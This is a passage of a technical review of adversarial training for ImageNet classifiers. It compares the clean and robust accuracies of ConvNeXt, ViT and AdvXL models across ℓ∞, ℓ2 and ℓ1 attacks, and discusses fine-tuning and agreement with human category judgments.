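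The matching is still loose, because the ordinary accuracies come from different sources and training recipes. For models in the torchvision library, Bunzel used the original weights rather than the later, improved ones, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller. The paper also seems to misattribute one result. It says Singh's ConvNeXt-B comes within 1.0 point of a leaderboard median of 82.5%, but that network's clean accuracy is only about 76%.

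Networks that started adversarial training from clean weights can be compared more closely. Before adversarial training, Singh and colleagues' small networks with a ConvStem had at most 80.9% clean accuracy, and their larger ones had at most 82.6%. Adversarial training therefore lowered ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy by at most 8.2 points (to 72.7%) and ConvNeXt-B's by at most 6.7 (to 75.9%). If ConvNeXt-B started at 82.6%, its error rate on clean images rose from 17.4% to 24.1%, an increase of more than a third. InternImage-T's accuracy dropped more, from 83.5% to 72.9% after 50 epochs.

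### Whether the loss is inherent

Bunzel cites work on both sides of this question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some tasks make a loss unavoidable. In their artificial task, the class y is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
- many weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise, where η is small

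A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of thousands of them predicts the class almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift every value by 2η turns the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the average now points to the wrong class. The strong feature survives the attack because it is much larger than the shift, but it is right only with probability p. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

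$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data cannot raise the limit, because it applies even to someone who knows exactly how the inputs are generated.

The proof does not show how closely photographs resemble this task. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the network's output to stay constant throughout the perturbation radius even where the true class probabilities change. They propose a definition that lets the output change with those probabilities.

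The other position is that robust models have lacked data and capacity. In Wang and colleagues' AdvXL runs, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K to 83.3% for a ViT-H trained with DataComp-1B, and robust accuracy rose with it. Their finished ViT-g reached 83.9%. That is 1.3 points above the leaderboard median in *VanillaBench*, which none of the 30 robust models there reached. (AdvXL is not among them.)

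These results show that much of the earlier models' low clean accuracy was avoidable, but adversarial training may still lower it. An ordinary ViT-g would also benefit from a billion more images, and Wang and colleagues do not report one trained on the same data. Moreover, 83.9% is still 7.1 points below the best ordinary model. EfficientNet-L1 is better evidence that the loss can be small, since *Smooth Adversarial Training* reports a difference of only 1.9 points between ordinary and adversarial training of that network.

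The two positions are compatible because a loss of clean accuracy could be both unavoidable and small. Training on ImageNet-1K alone with the ConvNeXt recipes above will probably reduce clean accuracy by about seven or eight points.

### Attacks in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms

Training against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 does not guarantee robustness to attacks in other norms, which can make larger changes to fewer pixel values. An ℓ2 attack with radius 2 that changes k values equally can move each by 2/√k. This exceeds 4/255 when k is below about 16,300, or 11% of the values in a 224×224 image. When k is 1,000, each value can move by about 16/255. An ℓ1 attack with radius 75 can move each value it changes by more than 4/255 if it changes fewer than about 4,800, or 3% of the values in the image.

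All the networks below trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B with ConvStem, 250 epochs | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 250 epochs | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
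| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, tested at 320×320 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Among the 224-pixel models, the ranking changes with the norm. Swin-B and both ConvNeXts beat the ViT-Bs under ℓ∞ attacks but trail them by 3 to 11 points under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The 50-epoch ViT-B has the highest ℓ1 accuracy in this group, although its ℓ∞ accuracy is 6 to 8 points below that of Swin-B and the ConvNeXts. ConvNeXt-L has higher ℓ∞ accuracy than ConvNeXt-B but not higher ℓ2 or ℓ1 accuracy, though it was also trained on a shorter schedule.

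Comparing accuracies across a row is less informative, because the three radii are conventions and do not represent equally strong attacks. For example, ViT-B's ℓ2 accuracy is higher than its ℓ∞ accuracy, but a large enough ℓ2 radius would reverse that. If an attacker can choose any of the three norms, a model's accuracy is at most the lowest figure in its row, which is 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B and 46.7% for ViT-g.

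Testing ConvNeXt-L on larger images, at 320×320 pixels, raised its ℓ2 accuracy by 9.2 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by 11.6, compared with 1.7 for ℓ∞. At a fixed radius, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are weaker on a larger image. When Singh and colleagues increased the ℓ2 radius in proportion to the image's width, higher resolution raised accuracy only slightly.

AdvXL's models finished training at 336×336 pixels, and their tests presumably used that size too. At that size, the same ℓ2 radius allows a third less change per value than at 224×224, and the same ℓ1 radius allows less than half as much. This inflates AdvXL's lead over the 224-pixel models in the table. Wang and colleagues calculated their improvements of 14.2 points in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1 from the ConvNeXt-L result at 320×320, which is a much fairer comparison. Most of those gains must therefore come from something other than resolution, such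 as the added data or the larger network.

Training against several norms at once is the direct remedy, but Singh and colleagues note that it gives lower accuracy under each norm than training against that norm alone.

### Perturbations larger than 4/255

Perturbations larger than 4/255 can still be hard to see, as Singh and colleagues point out, so an attacker has little reason to stop there. They trained a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem at 4/255 for 250 epochs, using two attack steps, and then tested it at other radii.

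| ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Loss from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 75.9% | – |
| 2/255 | 66.9% | 9.0 points |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 10.8 points |
| 6/255 | 43.8% | 12.3 points |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 13.4 points |

Accuracy falls gradually just beyond the training radius, but each further increase in perturbation size lowers it more than the last. The attack makes the network misclassify about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly at 4/255, and 60% of them at 8/255.

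To improve robustness at 8/255, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already robust at 4/255. They reasoned that such networks have some robustness at the larger radius and need only small adjustments. The procedure was short:

1. Load the weights of a network trained at 4/255.
2. Set the training radius to 8/255 and keep the two-step APGD attack and heavy augmentation.
3. Raise the learning rate to 0.0001 over five epochs. This peak is a tenth of the one in the original training.
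4. Train for 25 epochs in total.

They compared the results with networks from other groups that had trained at 8/255 from the start.

| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | From scratch | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | From scratch | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| XCiT-L | From scratch | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Fine-tuned | 67.5% | 28.2% |
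| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | Fine-tuned | 71.7% | 33.2% |

The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B beat XCiT-L on both measures, although it is slightly smaller. ConvNeXt-B's adversarial training took 225 passes per image, 150 at 4/255 and 75 at 8/255. If XCiT-L's 110 epochs used one attack step, as its training at 4/255 did, they would take 220 passes, so the two runs were about equally long, apart from ConvNeXt-B's clean pretraining.

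However, XCiT-L is a weak baseline. The ConvNeXt-B in the earlier table scores 30.4% at 8/255 without any training at that size, higher than XCiT-L's 28.7%. A better architecture and recipe at 4/255 therefore explain much of the lead, and the results do not show that fine-tuning beats training the same ConvNeXt-B at 8/255 from scratch.

Fine-tuning probably added more than the 2.8 points between 30.4% and 33.2% at 8/255. The fine-tuned network started from a 50-epoch ConvNeXt-B, which was 1.8 points less robust at 4/255 than the 250-epoch version and was probably below 30.4% at 8/255 too. Clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.7%. For someone who already has the 250-epoch model, that loss is worth weighing before switching, unless attacks at 8/255 are a serious concern.

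Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8/255 ConvNeXt-B on other datasets for 20 epochs. Robust accuracy at the same radius reached 58.2% on CIFAR-10, 54.8% on Flowers-102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower) and 34.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was 93.6%, 84.0% and 74.8%, respectively. A robust ImageNet network can therefore be a useful starting point for a smaller task, even if its robust accuracy on ImageNet is at most a third at this radius.

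### Agreement with human categories

An ideal robust classifier would ignore every change that people cannot see. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks also draw the line between categories where people do. They made each of their 1,008 pictures to divide two of the four networks in the study:

1. Choose two networks and assign each a different class, A or B, from a list of eight that includes lions, race cars and container ships.
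2. Give BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, a noise vector and a mixture of the two classes.
3. Score the resulting image x with the loss below, where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two networks.
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the generator's input and lower the loss, for up to 500 rounds of 22 candidates.

$$L(x)=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

The loss is low only if the first network gives A a high probability and the second gives B a high probability. It is 0.02 if both of these probabilities are 0.99, but at least 4.6 if both networks give A a probability of 0.99.

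The study kept three pictures for each of the 336 combinations of network pair and ordered class pair. Ten people chose between the two classes for each picture and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each network matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures aimed at it. To check that the experiment could have produced a higher match rate, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation between individuals. That network matched 85% to 88% of the simulated choices.

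Ambiguous pictures do not explain the mismatch, because the networks matched people only 45% to 55% of the time even when all ten agreed. The networks matched 48% to 53% of the answers that participants marked as certain, while the majority choice of the other participants matched about 93%.

Part of the failure is specific to the network under attack. Each of the four networks matched 65% to 72% of human choices on pictures made so that two other networks would disagree, well above chance but below the level of agreement between humans. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, did better on these pictures than ViT-B and Swin-L. Among 17 other robust networks, accuracy under PGD-100 did not correlate significantly with agreement with humans, although only a fairly strong correlation would have been detectable in a sample of 17.

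These results don't contradict the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within 4/255 of its training images, and the generated pictures did not have to stay that close to any photograph. The study did not test ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to human categories or further from them. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore bring networks' classifications closer to people's while still leaving a large gap.
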